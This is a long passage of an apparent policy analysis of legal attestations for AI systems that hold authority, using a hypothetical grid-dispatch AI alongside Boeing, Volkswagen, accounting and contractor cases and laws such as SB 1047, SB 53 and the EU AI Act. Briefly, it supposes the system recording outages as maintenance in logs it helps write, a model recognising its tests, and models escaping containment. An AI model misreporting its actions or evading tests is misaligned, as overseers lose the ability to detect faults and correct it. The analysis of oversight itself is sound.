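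The FAA also lacked information about how much power MCAS had. In March 2016 two Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more authority to move the tail surface at low speed. Within hours Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operations manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The House investigators could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps. An attestation for Dispatch 3 could go out of date in the same way if the developer gave the system control of more circuits and told only some of the people who relied on the attestation.

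In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had intentionally misled the FAA about MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility, and the department deferred prosecution under an agreement with the company. According to the department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, it found in May 2024 that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. The court rejected a plea agreement in December 2024. The department then agreed not to prosecute, and in November 2025 the judge granted its request to dismiss the charge.

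Fortune (2025) reports that Boeing promised in return to pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for the victims' families, and its own safety and quality measures. It could also choose its own compliance consultant. According to Claims Journal (2025), the judge wrote that the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability" but that he had no power to reject it because the prosecutors had not acted in bad faith. Families of the victims challenged the outcome, and the Fifth Circuit appeals court turned them down (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 2026).

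The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash, for more than 18 months. It also stopped Boeing from issuing the airworthiness certificate that each MAX needs before delivery. In September 2025, Boeing began issuing some of these certificates again, in alternate weeks, and in July 2026 the FAA restored the power for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, according to Airways. That decision does not let Boeing approve its own designs. The Inspector General made 14 recommendations on certification and oversight, and the FAA accepted them all, but the audit left it unclear whether the FAA's oversight could identify the next serious risk at Boeing.

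### Chief executives and their accounts

A company's accounts are easier to check than an aircraft's software, and a named person signs for them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executives of publicly traded American companies to certify their financial statements, and makes it a crime to knowingly certify a false one. Congress passed the Act after a series of accounting scandals, partly to increase investors' trust in the figures.

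Researchers could test whether the signature told investors anything because of an order that came just before the Act. On 27 June 2002 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, told the chief executives and finance chiefs of 688 large companies to certify their earnings numbers by 14 August. If investors learned something from a certificate, the company's share price should have moved when it arrived. An event study measures this by subtracting the movement that the wider market would lead one to expect:

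abnormal return = actual return − expected return

If a share normally moves with the market and gains 3 per cent on a day when the market gains 1 per cent, its abnormal return is 2 per cent. Averaging over many companies removes much of the effect of unrelated news.

Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem's *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (2007) found no notable market reaction around the dates on which companies certified. Share prices did not react around 15 August either, when investors could see which companies had missed the deadline. Haslem's explanation, in a Florida State University announcement (2007), was that "the market had already sorted out which were good or bad".

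*CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) examined the same order and found, on average, positive abnormal returns for the companies that certified. It argues that certification made the companies' disclosures more credible and narrowed the gap between what managers and owners knew. Event studies are sensitive to the choice of dates and companies, and investors who expected a company to sign may have raised its price in advance. Because the studies disagree, it is unclear whether the signatures informed investors, but any effect was probably not large, since careful researchers can miss it.

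Neither result shows whether signing made executives more careful. A chief executive who must sign may ask the finance department harder questions, and the accounts may improve as a result. An event study would not detect that improvement if the share price did not react on the day.

The studies are also a poor guide to how much a grid operator would learn from an AI developer's signature. Investors in a large company have years of published accounts, outside auditors and analysts. If they had already identified the weak companies, they had little to learn from the signatures. A grid operator knows much less about Dispatch 3, so it could learn more from an honest signature but would also find it harder to notice a false one.

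### Contractors who scored their own security

The American defence industry provides an unusually direct comparison between a company's report about itself and an outsider's findings. Some defence contracts require companies to implement a list of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and contractors report their own scores to the Defense Department on a scale from −203 to 110.

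In January 2021 a Massachusetts contractor, MORSECORP, reported a score of 104 for its own cybersecurity. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was actually −142. On the 313-point scale, the first score is 98 per cent of the way up and the second about 19 per cent. According to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, the company admitted that for the three years up to January 2021 it had lacked a consolidated written security plan for each of its systems. It also admitted leaving out controls whose absence could lead to serious exploitation of its network or the theft of defence information.

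MORSECORP's admissions do not establish that it knew its score of 104 was wrong when it reported it. It could no longer claim ignorance after a lower outside assessment in July 2022, yet it left the figure in the government's system until June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) describes this as the first settlement under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government, based on a contractor's failure to promptly update its own score after receiving a lower one from an outside assessor.

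The consultant's check worked, but the result went to the company, which had a reason to withhold it. Bass, Berry & Sims' *Key Takeaways from DOJ’s Continued Cybersecurity Enforcement* reports that MORSECORP's own head of security sued in January 2023, under a provision that lets private people sue on the government's behalf. The complaint alleged that false statements about security had helped the company win contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. The company settled for $4.6 million, of which the whistleblower received $851,000.

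This was the ninth settlement in a federal campaign, begun in 2021, against cybersecurity fraud, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ’s Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025). The two largest before it were $11 million each. Nine settlements are too few to show how many contractors overstate their scores, and an overstatement as extreme as MORSECORP's is unlikely to be typical. But the Defense Department could not have told from a reported score of 104 whether the contractor had overstated it.

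Under a policy that began in 2022, federal agencies had to obtain a statement from each software vendor that it had developed its software in line with NIST's guidance (Davis Wright Tremaine, *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach*, 2026). The White House approved a common form for these statements in March 2024. On 23 January 2026 its budget office withdrew the requirement, and agencies now set their own rules (Inside Government Contracts, *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement*, 2026). They may still use the form (Morrison Foerster, *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements*, 2026).

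MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements* reports that Russell Vought, the head of the budget office, called the old processes "unproven and burdensome" and complained that they put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Steve Lipner of SAFECode, an industry group, disagreed about the burden, writing in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that any organisation with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the underlying NIST framework anyway. His main concern was that the form covered only some of the framework's practices.

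Both may be right, since a form can be easy for good companies to sign and still give agencies little information if nobody checks it. The form also covered how a company developed its software, not how secure the software was, and a company can follow every recommended practice and still ship a serious flaw. An AI developer that attests only to its process, for example by stating that it followed its own safety framework, likewise leaves open whether its system is safe.

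### What separated the better cases from the worse

In these cases, more official approval before sale did not lead to better outcomes. Volkswagen and Boeing both needed a regulator's certificate. Ordinary car safety requires none, and the cases include no failure there to match theirs. This pattern is only suggestive with so few cases, and aircraft would hardly be safer if the FAA stopped approving designs. But it fits the details of each case, since most of the damage came from checks that the maker could anticipate, or from findings that never reached anyone willing to act on them.

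| Case | Measurable standard | Later check | Way to withdraw or correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| US vehicle safety | Yes, with set test procedures | Random tests of new vehicles | Recall, with 67 per cent completion in 2010–2014 |
| Volkswagen diesels | Yes, emissions limits | Official test failed; measurements in use succeeded years later | Possible, but earlier pollution remains |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Partly; it rested on an assumed pilot response | FAA understood MCAS fully only after a crash | Grounding, after 346 deaths |
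| Company accounts | Yes, accounting rules | Outside auditors | Corrected figures, but investors have already traded |
| Contractors' security scores | Yes, a list of controls | Consultant's finding stayed with the company until an insider sued | Corrected score, but stolen data stays stolen |
| Dispatch 3 | For some claims | Possible, but severe shortages are rare | Removal from the control room, if people can replace it |

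Dispatch 3 could partly meet the first condition. A regulator could write standards for how quickly the system restores the grid's frequency and how many minutes a dispatcher needs to take over. The 737 MAX shows that such a standard can rest on a weak assumption about people. If the takeover time comes from drills that dispatchers knew about, it may be as optimistic as the four seconds that the guidelines allowed a pilot to respond. The regulator would still have to judge whether the cuts are fair.

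A later check is possible too, because the operator can record every order the system gives. The difficulty is time. Suppose that a regulator tests one system in ten each year, chosen at random. A car model that stays on sale for eight years then has a 57 per cent chance of at least one test:

1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.57

An AI system that its developer replaces after six months has about a 5 per cent chance of being tested. To get the same protection, the regulator would have to test AI systems far more often, or test every version before it replaces the previous one. The results would also have to go straight to the operator and the regulator. In the MORSECORP case, an accurate outside score went unused for almost a year because only the company received it.

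A signatory also has to be able to pay for the damage. People could hold Volkswagen and Boeing to their certificates partly because both companies had the money to compensate victims and repair their products. The largest AI developers could cover a good deal of damage, but a small company that builds a dispatch system on another firm's model might not survive one regional blackout. An operator can prepare for this by asking for insurance or a deposit in advance. As with an air crash, compensation would not undo the loss of a patient whose life support failed.

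### Recalling a system that holds authority

An AI system can be easier to recall than a car. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can switch it off for every customer in an afternoon, without waiting for owners to visit a garage. If the developer has published the model's weights, anyone may have a copy, and no recall can reach every copy.

It is harder to undo what the system has already done. Withdrawing Dispatch 3 would prevent the next bad order, just as withdrawing a faulty car prevents the next accident, but it would not make up for a freezing night that people spent without power, or release the grid from commitments the system had already signed. Likewise, when a system wrongly refuses people loans or benefits, some of them will have lost a house or a job by the time anyone corrects the decision. An operator can limit this harm by giving the system authority only over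 decisions that can be reversed later, but many decisions in a grid emergency cannot.

Somebody must also notice the fault. NHTSA can test a car itself, regardless of what the maker has written about it. But much of the evidence about Dispatch 3 would come from logs that the system helps to write. If it recorded outages as maintenance, the logs would lack the evidence needed to justify a recall. Readings from customers' meters would reveal the outages, but only if the operator compared them with the logs. The West Virginia measurements revealed diesel cars' real emissions in a similar way.

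To repair a model, a developer has to retrain it or change its instructions. Unlike replacing a car's brake, this may change behavior unrelated to the original fault. The old attestation would lapse, so the repaired model needs new tests and a new signature. Until then, the operator has to manage shortages with people or another system.

Grounding the 737 MAX was expensive, but airlines could fly other aircraft in the meantime. A grid operator without practised dispatchers would have no substitute for a recalled AI system. If several regions used the same system, a recall would remove it from all of them at once, possibly during a winter storm, and a regulator who knew this might leave the system running despite doubts about it. An operator that wants to be able to recall Dispatch 3 therefore has to keep paying for dispatchers and their takeover drills, however well the system has performed.

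## Legal duties on AI developers to attest

American chief executives certify their accounts and carmakers certify their cars because the law requires it. The best-known attempt to require similar statements from AI developers was California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. By August, lawmakers had changed what a developer had to state, which official received the statement and how sure the signer had to be. Anyone drafting a duty to attest would face the same choices. But every version of the bill concerned catastrophic harm, so a grid operator would not have learned from a developer's statement whether Dispatch 3 should decide who loses power.

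### A certificate for a model that did not exist yet

Under a California bill, as amended on 16 April 2024, a developer could make its first sworn claim about a model before training it. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and models likely to perform as well as those. Before training one, a developer had to take precautions such as writing a safety protocol and making sure it could shut the model down. It could skip these precautions by claiming a "limited duty exemption" if it could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one. A hazardous capability was one that would make it much easier to cause harms such as mass casualties with a biological weapon or $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

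Nobody can test a model before training it, so the claim rested on a comparison. The planned model had to be weaker than a model known to be harmless on every relevant benchmark, and no more capable in general. The harmless model could be one outside the bill's scope that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities, or one that already had an exemption. The developer then certified its reasons, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. One of the main disputes about the bill was whether executives should face perjury charges over such a forecast.

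A developer could therefore exempt a model by comparing it with a stronger one it had already exempted. If the first exemption was wrong, both certificates would depend on the same mistake. An earlier draft had required every developer to consider whether it could make such a safety determination. The April amendments made this step optional, so a developer that was unsure could take the precautions instead of swearing that its model qualified for an exemption.

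A developer that made an honest mistake still complied if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had taken the full precautions. For example, a company that forecast its new model would be poor at hacking, then found in tests after training that the model was very good at it, could report this and avoid blame for the forecast. This gave developers a reason to test finished models promptly, but it did not protect them if a customer found a fault three months later.

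For late discoveries, the exemption counted as unreasonable from the start if the developer had ignored a foreseeable risk or a foreseeable weakness in its tests. A risk was foreseeable if, by the time of release, the developer of a comparable model or a body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology had identified it. The text did not require the other developer to have published its finding, so a company might have had to answer for a risk that only a rival knew about.

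A developer could also claim the exemption after testing the finished model, in a second sworn certificate that gave its methods and results. Developers without an exemption had to certify every year, under penalty of perjury, that they were complying with the bill, and the chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign. The annual certificate covered the model's hazardous capabilities, the test results and the risk that harm would occur even if the developer followed its own safety protocol. The Frontier Model Division was to review these certificates and publish a summary of its findings.

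### From assurance to care

In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed dropping the exemption. Its bill analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), describes a version in which every developer would assess its finished model before using or releasing it. Developers would still certify their compliance each year, and from 2028 they would also need a certificate from a state-accredited auditor. Industry groups such as the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed the bill. The committee replied that the bill's requirements were "not onerous" and broadly matched procedures that developers already claimed to follow.

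If that was right, the bill would mainly have attached legal consequences to claims that companies were already making voluntarily. But the companies may have been claiming less than the committee supposed, since Stelling and colleagues found the companies' published frameworks vague the following year.

The final text, which the California Legislature passed at the end of August 2024, had no perjury clause or Frontier Model Division, and developers now had to send their annual statement to the Attorney General. Lawmakers had also changed the standard for developers. In the June version, a company's safety protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that it would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning mass casualties or damage on the scale of $500 million. The final version required the company to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing such a model.

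Assurance concerns the result, while care concerns the developer's conduct. Suppose a company has run every test that a competent developer would run, but cannot tell whether its model behaved well because it recognised the tests. Its officer could honestly attest that the company took care, but might have to refuse to attest to reasonable assurance that the model is safe. Courts can also judge care more easily, because they apply that standard in ordinary negligence cases. But readers would learn less about the model from a statement about care.

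The final text listed four considerations for a court judging a developer's care: the quality of the protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. A developer in a careless industry might look careful by comparison. The bill reduced that danger by making all four considerations relevant "but not conclusive", so a court could still have found the whole industry careless.

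### What the officer would have signed

A developer had to send its signed statement within 30 days of first releasing the model or first using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, and then every year while the model stayed in use. As in April, the chief technology officer or a more senior officer had to sign it. The statement had to contain at least three things.

The developer's attestation had to include an assessment of the critical harms that the model might cause or help to cause, along with the outcome of the developer's own assessment before release. It also had to assess the risk that following the safety protocol would not be enough to prevent those harms. A company attesting to its own compliance would normally prefer to leave out that risk, and an officer who called it negligible might have to defend that judgment after an accident.

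The third requirement, new since April, was that the officer describe how he or she had verified compliance, including the materials reviewed, the tests behind the statement and the contact details of any outsiders relied on. This addressed a problem that OpenAI had in 2026, when its leaders did not know the significance of what their staff had noticed. A required list of materials would not have made those leaders better informed, but if it had contained no monitoring records, the Attorney General could have asked why.

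The officer's statement covered compliance with a whole section of the bill, including its ban on releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. By signing, the officer therefore vouched that any remaining risk was reasonable, even though the bill did not ask for an explicit declaration that the model was safe. This is a value judgement, like the last lines of the Dispatch 3 statement, but the bill limited it to disasters.

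A developer could file the first statement up to 30 days after the public had started using the model. A developer that had filed one for a covered model did not need to file another for a derivative, which included the model combined with other software. If the same company had built Dispatch 3 by connecting its model to a grid's control software, its first statement about the model would have been enough, even though the new software gave the model power over circuits.

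The bill also required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from January 2026. The auditor would assess the company's compliance and internal controls, list any violations and sign the report. The company had to publish a redacted copy and let the Attorney General see the full one. It also had to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. An auditor could therefore have checked much of what the officer signed, though the bill did not require the audit to come before the statement.

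### The veto and its reasons

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might become just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even basic uses of a large model, without considering whether the system worked in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions. Neither objection concerned the requirement for an officer's signature.

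The complaint that SB 1047 ignored the setting in which a model is used matters most for systems that hold authority. The bill would have imposed the same duties for a large model that helped people write birthday cards as for one that ran part of a power grid, and none for a small model that ran the grid. A duty to attest fitness for authority would have to depend on what the system decides. But the setting is a poor guide to the harms SB 1047 covered. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous even if its developer sells it only as a writing assistant, and a regulator can at least measure the computing used in training.

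Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose final report came out in June 2025. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed its recommendations, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. It too applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so the governor had accepted a threshold based on size. SB 53 differed from the vetoed bill in how much it required of the companies above that threshold.

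### SB 53 and the ban on false statements

The text of California's SB 53 in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), does not require any officer to sign a statement. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a frontier AI framework, follow it, and review it every year. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. With each new model, they must publish a report, which can be a system card, summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

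SB 53 prohibits all frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. Only large developers face a civil penalty for such statements.

This goes further than a signed annual form in one respect, because it covers what a company says in a blog post or an interview as well as in official filings. It also covers statements that are literally true but misleading, so a developer that published only its most reassuring test results could have broken the law.

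The ban exempts a statement only if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, so sincerity alone is no defence. If OpenAI's leaders had announced in June 2026 that its test models were safely contained, they might have believed it, since they didn't understand what their own staff had seen. A court would have had to decide whether it was reasonable to make the announcement without a procedure for finding out what staff had seen.

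The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) calls the law a "very light-touch approach" and lists the good-faith exception among the changes made in response to the bill's opponents. Lawmakers also removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and lowered the maximum penalty. They ended public access to developers' assessments of models used internally, and the state receives only confidential summaries of these assessments. Anthropic supported the bill, while the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it.

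SB 53 also lacks SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. A developer can publish an honest report that the risk is high and still release the model, if its own framework allows this. The report gives readers better information than a signed assurance would, but the law doesn't require anyone to use it to decide whether the model should be released.

SB 53 would do little to help a grid operator. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The law would not cover a false claim that Dispatch 3 shares out power cuts fairly, though ordinary fraud laws might. Its most relevant duty is a minor one, which requires developers to publish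 each model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. A developer could include a restriction against letting the model control a grid without supervision, so an operator would be wise to check.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks, and it lets the state's Attorney General sue them over false statements. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Illinois has its own frontier safety statute, SB 315, which the office of Massachusetts congresswoman Lori Trahan describes as closely related to the California and New York laws.

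The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers must generally keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on their models. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act presumes are those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must also evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The European Commission's AI Office supervises these developers.

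A voluntary code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, comes closer to an attestation. Before releasing a model, a signatory must tell the AI Office why it considers the systemic risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. Those conditions resemble the lapse clause in the Dispatch 3 statement and give the AI Office something specific to check later.

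The AI Act will require the provider of a high-risk system, probably including the developer of Dispatch 3, to sign a declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements. Of all these duties, the declaration is the closest to an attestation of fitness, because it concerns one system with a stated purpose. But it shows only that the provider claims to have met the Act's requirements, which do not specify who should lose power first. The EU has postponed the duty for systems of this kind to December 2027.

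| Law or bill | Who speaks | What they state | When | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, April 2024 draft | The developer for an exemption; otherwise its chief technology officer or a more senior officer | Reasons for the exemption, or compliance, dangerous abilities and the risk that the protocol is not enough | Before training or after testing; yearly without an exemption | Frontier Model Division |
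| SB 1047, August 2024, vetoed | Chief technology officer or a more senior officer | Compliance, possible critical harms, the risk that the protocol is not enough, and how the officer checked | Within 30 days of first use or release, then yearly | Outside auditor every year; Attorney General |
| SB 53, in force | The company; no officer has to sign | Its framework and summaries of its risk assessments | With each new model; framework reviewed yearly | No compulsory audit; Attorney General can sue |
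| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The company | How it manages severe risks; incidents | Incidents within 72 hours | State oversight office; Attorney General can sue |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The company | Technical documentation; for the most powerful models, systemic risks and serious incidents | Throughout the model's life | AI Office |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider, by signed declaration | That the system meets the Act's requirements | Before sale, from December 2027 for systems like Dispatch 3 | National authorities |

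### Federal bills up to December 2026

Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by 2 December 2026, and states were moving ahead without one (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The main federal proposal on frontier models began as a 269-page draft that Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released in June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The two then split the draft into separate bills, and the one on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act, followed on 23 July. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a floor vote in December was possible (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

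The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office sets out duties that grow with a company's size. All frontier developers would publish a report with each new model. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also publish a framework and pay for an annual independent audit of whether they follow it. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also need a federally licensed verifier. The summary does not mention a signed statement by a company officer, so the duty to vouch would fall mainly on outside auditors and verifiers.

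Under the bill, an auditor would check only whether a company follows its own framework. The verifier would have the harder job of judging whether the company's precautions achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

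That definition could permit a great deal of risk. Suppose a verifier expects a model to produce benefits worth $50 billion and sees a 10 per cent chance of a disaster costing $100 billion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so on a simple calculation the model passes, even though the people harmed might not be the people who benefit. A verifier could weigh the risks and benefits more cautiously, but the definition does not require it to, and a developer would have a strong incentive to argue for a high estimate of the benefits.

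Under the bill, the verifier could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to fall short, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out. SB 53 has no comparable provision holding anyone outside the company responsible for a reassuring report.

The July version would also have barred states from imposing new duties on developers about transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. A state probably could not have revived SB 1047's officer statement. But the bill preserved state rules on how people use AI, so a state utility regulator could still have required a grid operator to obtain an attestation from the developer before letting Dispatch 3 control circuits.

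Trahan released a new outline on 19 November that would let more protective state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of the month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version also adds audits and disclosures for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

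Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but a Republican remains in the White House. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), thinks this makes the scope and timing of any federal AI law uncertain. President Trump's Executive Order 14365, of December 2025, directs a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws.

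### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. He called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

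The accord, like a product warranty, is a promise rather than an attestation, because a company that promises to have internal controls has not yet said whether they work.

There is a reasonable case for the accord. It binds rivals at the same time, if only morally, and the race model of Armstrong and colleagues suggests that a company takes more care when it expects its competitors to do the same. It could also start sooner than a law Congress has been unable to pass. Voluntary practice has led to legislation before. According to SB 53's opening findings, the major developers had already adopted frontier AI frameworks as best practice, and the law then made them compulsory because not every company's reporting was good enough.

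The case against the accord starts from the same race model, in which each team is tempted to break such an agreement in secret. The accord has no penalty to deter this, and a signatory can dismiss its auditor without breaking any law. Developers outside the accord, including the Chinese ones, have promised nothing, so signatories can still cite competition as a reason to loosen their controls. Politicians who oppose regulation could cite the accord as a reason not to pass a binding law. Trump said on the day of the signing that he would never "stifle" AI.

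SB 53 may give the accord slightly more force than its signatories intended. A company that announces its new controls are keeping catastrophic risk under control has made a statement about how it manages that risk. If the statement is materially false, California's Attorney General can sue unless the company made it reasonably and in good faith.

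## What penalties for false attestation can achieve

SB 53 makes it illegal for a developer to mislead people about catastrophic risk. The more a lie would cost developers, the more believable the law makes them. Suppose the developer of Dispatch 3 knows the system is unfit and can win the grid operator's contract only by attesting that it is fit. A company that cared only about profit would weigh the value of the contract against the penalty it risked.

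### When lying stops paying

The economist Gary Becker analysed offences this way in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A penalty deters a calculating offender only if its size, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds the gain:

chance of proof × penalty > gain

If a contract is worth $100 million and the state has a 20 per cent chance of proving that the developer lied to win it, the penalty has to exceed $500 million to deter the lie. If the chance of proof is 5 per cent, it has to exceed $2 billion.

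The gain from lying is how much more the developer makes by lying than by taking its best honest alternative. If the developer could repair Dispatch 3 for $30 million and then win the contract honestly, the lie saves it only $30 million, and any penalty above $150 million would deter it. Lying is therefore most tempting when nobody knows how to repair the fault.

The chance of proving that a statement was false is the product of three chances. Someone has to discover the falsehood, the state has to sue, and a court has to find against the company. If those chances are 50, 80 and 50 per cent, the overall chance is 20 per cent. An obstacle at any stage raises the penalty needed to deter false statements.

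Courts can also make an offender hand over its profits (disgorgement). On its own this deters little, because a company that lies ends up no worse off than an honest one if it is caught, and keeps the money if it isn't. Combined with a penalty, disgorgement reduces the penalty needed, which in the example would have to exceed $400 million instead of $500 million. Delay increases it. If the company would pay five years after the lie, and values money a year from now at 10 per cent less than money today, the $500 million threshold rises to about $847 million.

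Customers can punish a company too. A developer caught lying about Dispatch 3 would probably lose other contracts, and that loss counts towards the penalty in Becker's condition. It could outweigh any fine for a developer with many cautious customers, but it would matter much less to one whose customers had no other supplier.

### What the law can charge

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets the penalties for violating SB 53. A large developer can be penalized up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Violations include making a prohibited false statement, omitting a required document or incident report, and failing to follow the company's own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. If the chance of proving a lie is 20 per cent, the maximum penalty for one violation deters only lies worth less than $200,000 to the developer.

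In September 2026 Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. At that rate the company takes in $1 million about every seven and a half minutes.

SB 1047 would have capped the penalty for a first violation at 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for a later one at 30 per cent. For a model with $1 billion of training compute, the maximum would have been $100 million and then $300 million. These penalties would have applied only if the violation had harmed people or property or had put public safety in imminent danger. If a lie about that model had a one in ten chance of leading to such harm, and the state then had an even chance of proving the violation, the expected penalty for a first offence would have been at most $5 million.

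The European Union's penalties are much larger. The European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent breaches. These include giving misleading answers to the Commission's requests for information. The table applies each maximum to a company with $70 billion in turnover and a $1 billion training run. Its last row covers California's general law against unfair competition, which the state has used against OpenAI.

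| Law | Maximum | Amount for this company | Largest gain deterred at a 20% chance of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | $200,000 |
| SB 1047 (vetoed), after harm or imminent danger | 10% of training compute, then 30% | $100 million, then $300 million | $20 million, then $60 million |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of turnover | $2.1 billion | $420 million |
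| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation | $2,500 | $500 |

Only the EU's maximum penalty would deter the $100 million lie, and regulators often impose far less than the maximum. The EU's data protection law allows fines of up to 4 per cent of turnover, but the €1.2 billion fine that Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta under that law in 2023, a record at the time, was about 1 per cent of Meta's turnover.

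The American penalties apply per violation, so the total can be large if a court counts many. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted individual communications, such as brochures, at $1,250 each. An AI developer issues far fewer statements about risk than a medical company distributes brochures, though millions of people may read each statement. A company that cannot predict how a court will count violations cannot work out its expected penalty, and this uncertainty may make cautious companies more careful and reckless ones less careful.

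### What the signer has to know

Most laws punish a false statement only if the speaker knew, or should have known, that it was false. This knowledge requirement varies in strictness. Perjury requires actual knowledge. The EU's rules also cover negligence, and SB 53 excuses a company only if it spoke in good faith and its statement was reasonable in the circumstances.

Legislators have good reason to include such a requirement. If a law imposed a $500 million penalty for every false attestation, whatever the signer had believed, a careful developer that was 95 per cent sure of its system would face an expected penalty of $25 million, assuming every error came to light. If the contract was worth $20 million, the developer would refuse to sign even though its system was very probably fit. The operator could then learn little about the system from the refusal.

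But the requirement also protects liars who can plausibly claim they were mistaken. To prove a lie, the state has to show what somebody believed, usually from the company's internal records. This is even harder when knowledge is spread across a company, as it was at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face.

The requirement can also reward a developer for not looking for faults. Suppose the developer of Dispatch 3 thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that one more test would show the system logging outages as maintenance. If it runs the test and finds the fault, it must either give up the $100 million contract or sign a statement it knows to be false. If it skips the test, it can sign in good faith. The test therefore costs the developer $20 million on average, on top of the price of running it, even though the operator would have paid for the result.

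A "should have known" standard reduces this advantage if courts can say which tests a reasonable developer would have run, but no settled list of tests exists for AI systems that hold authority. SB 1047 required the officer to describe the evidence, which would at least have made a missing test visible.

Legislators can also set lower penalties for those who report their own offences. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), by Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, showed that this can be done without weakening deterrence. With a $500 million penalty and a 20 per cent chance of proof, a company that had lied would face an average penalty of $100 million, so it would confess if confessing cost slightly less. Lying would still cost nearly as much on average, and the operator would learn about the fault sooner.

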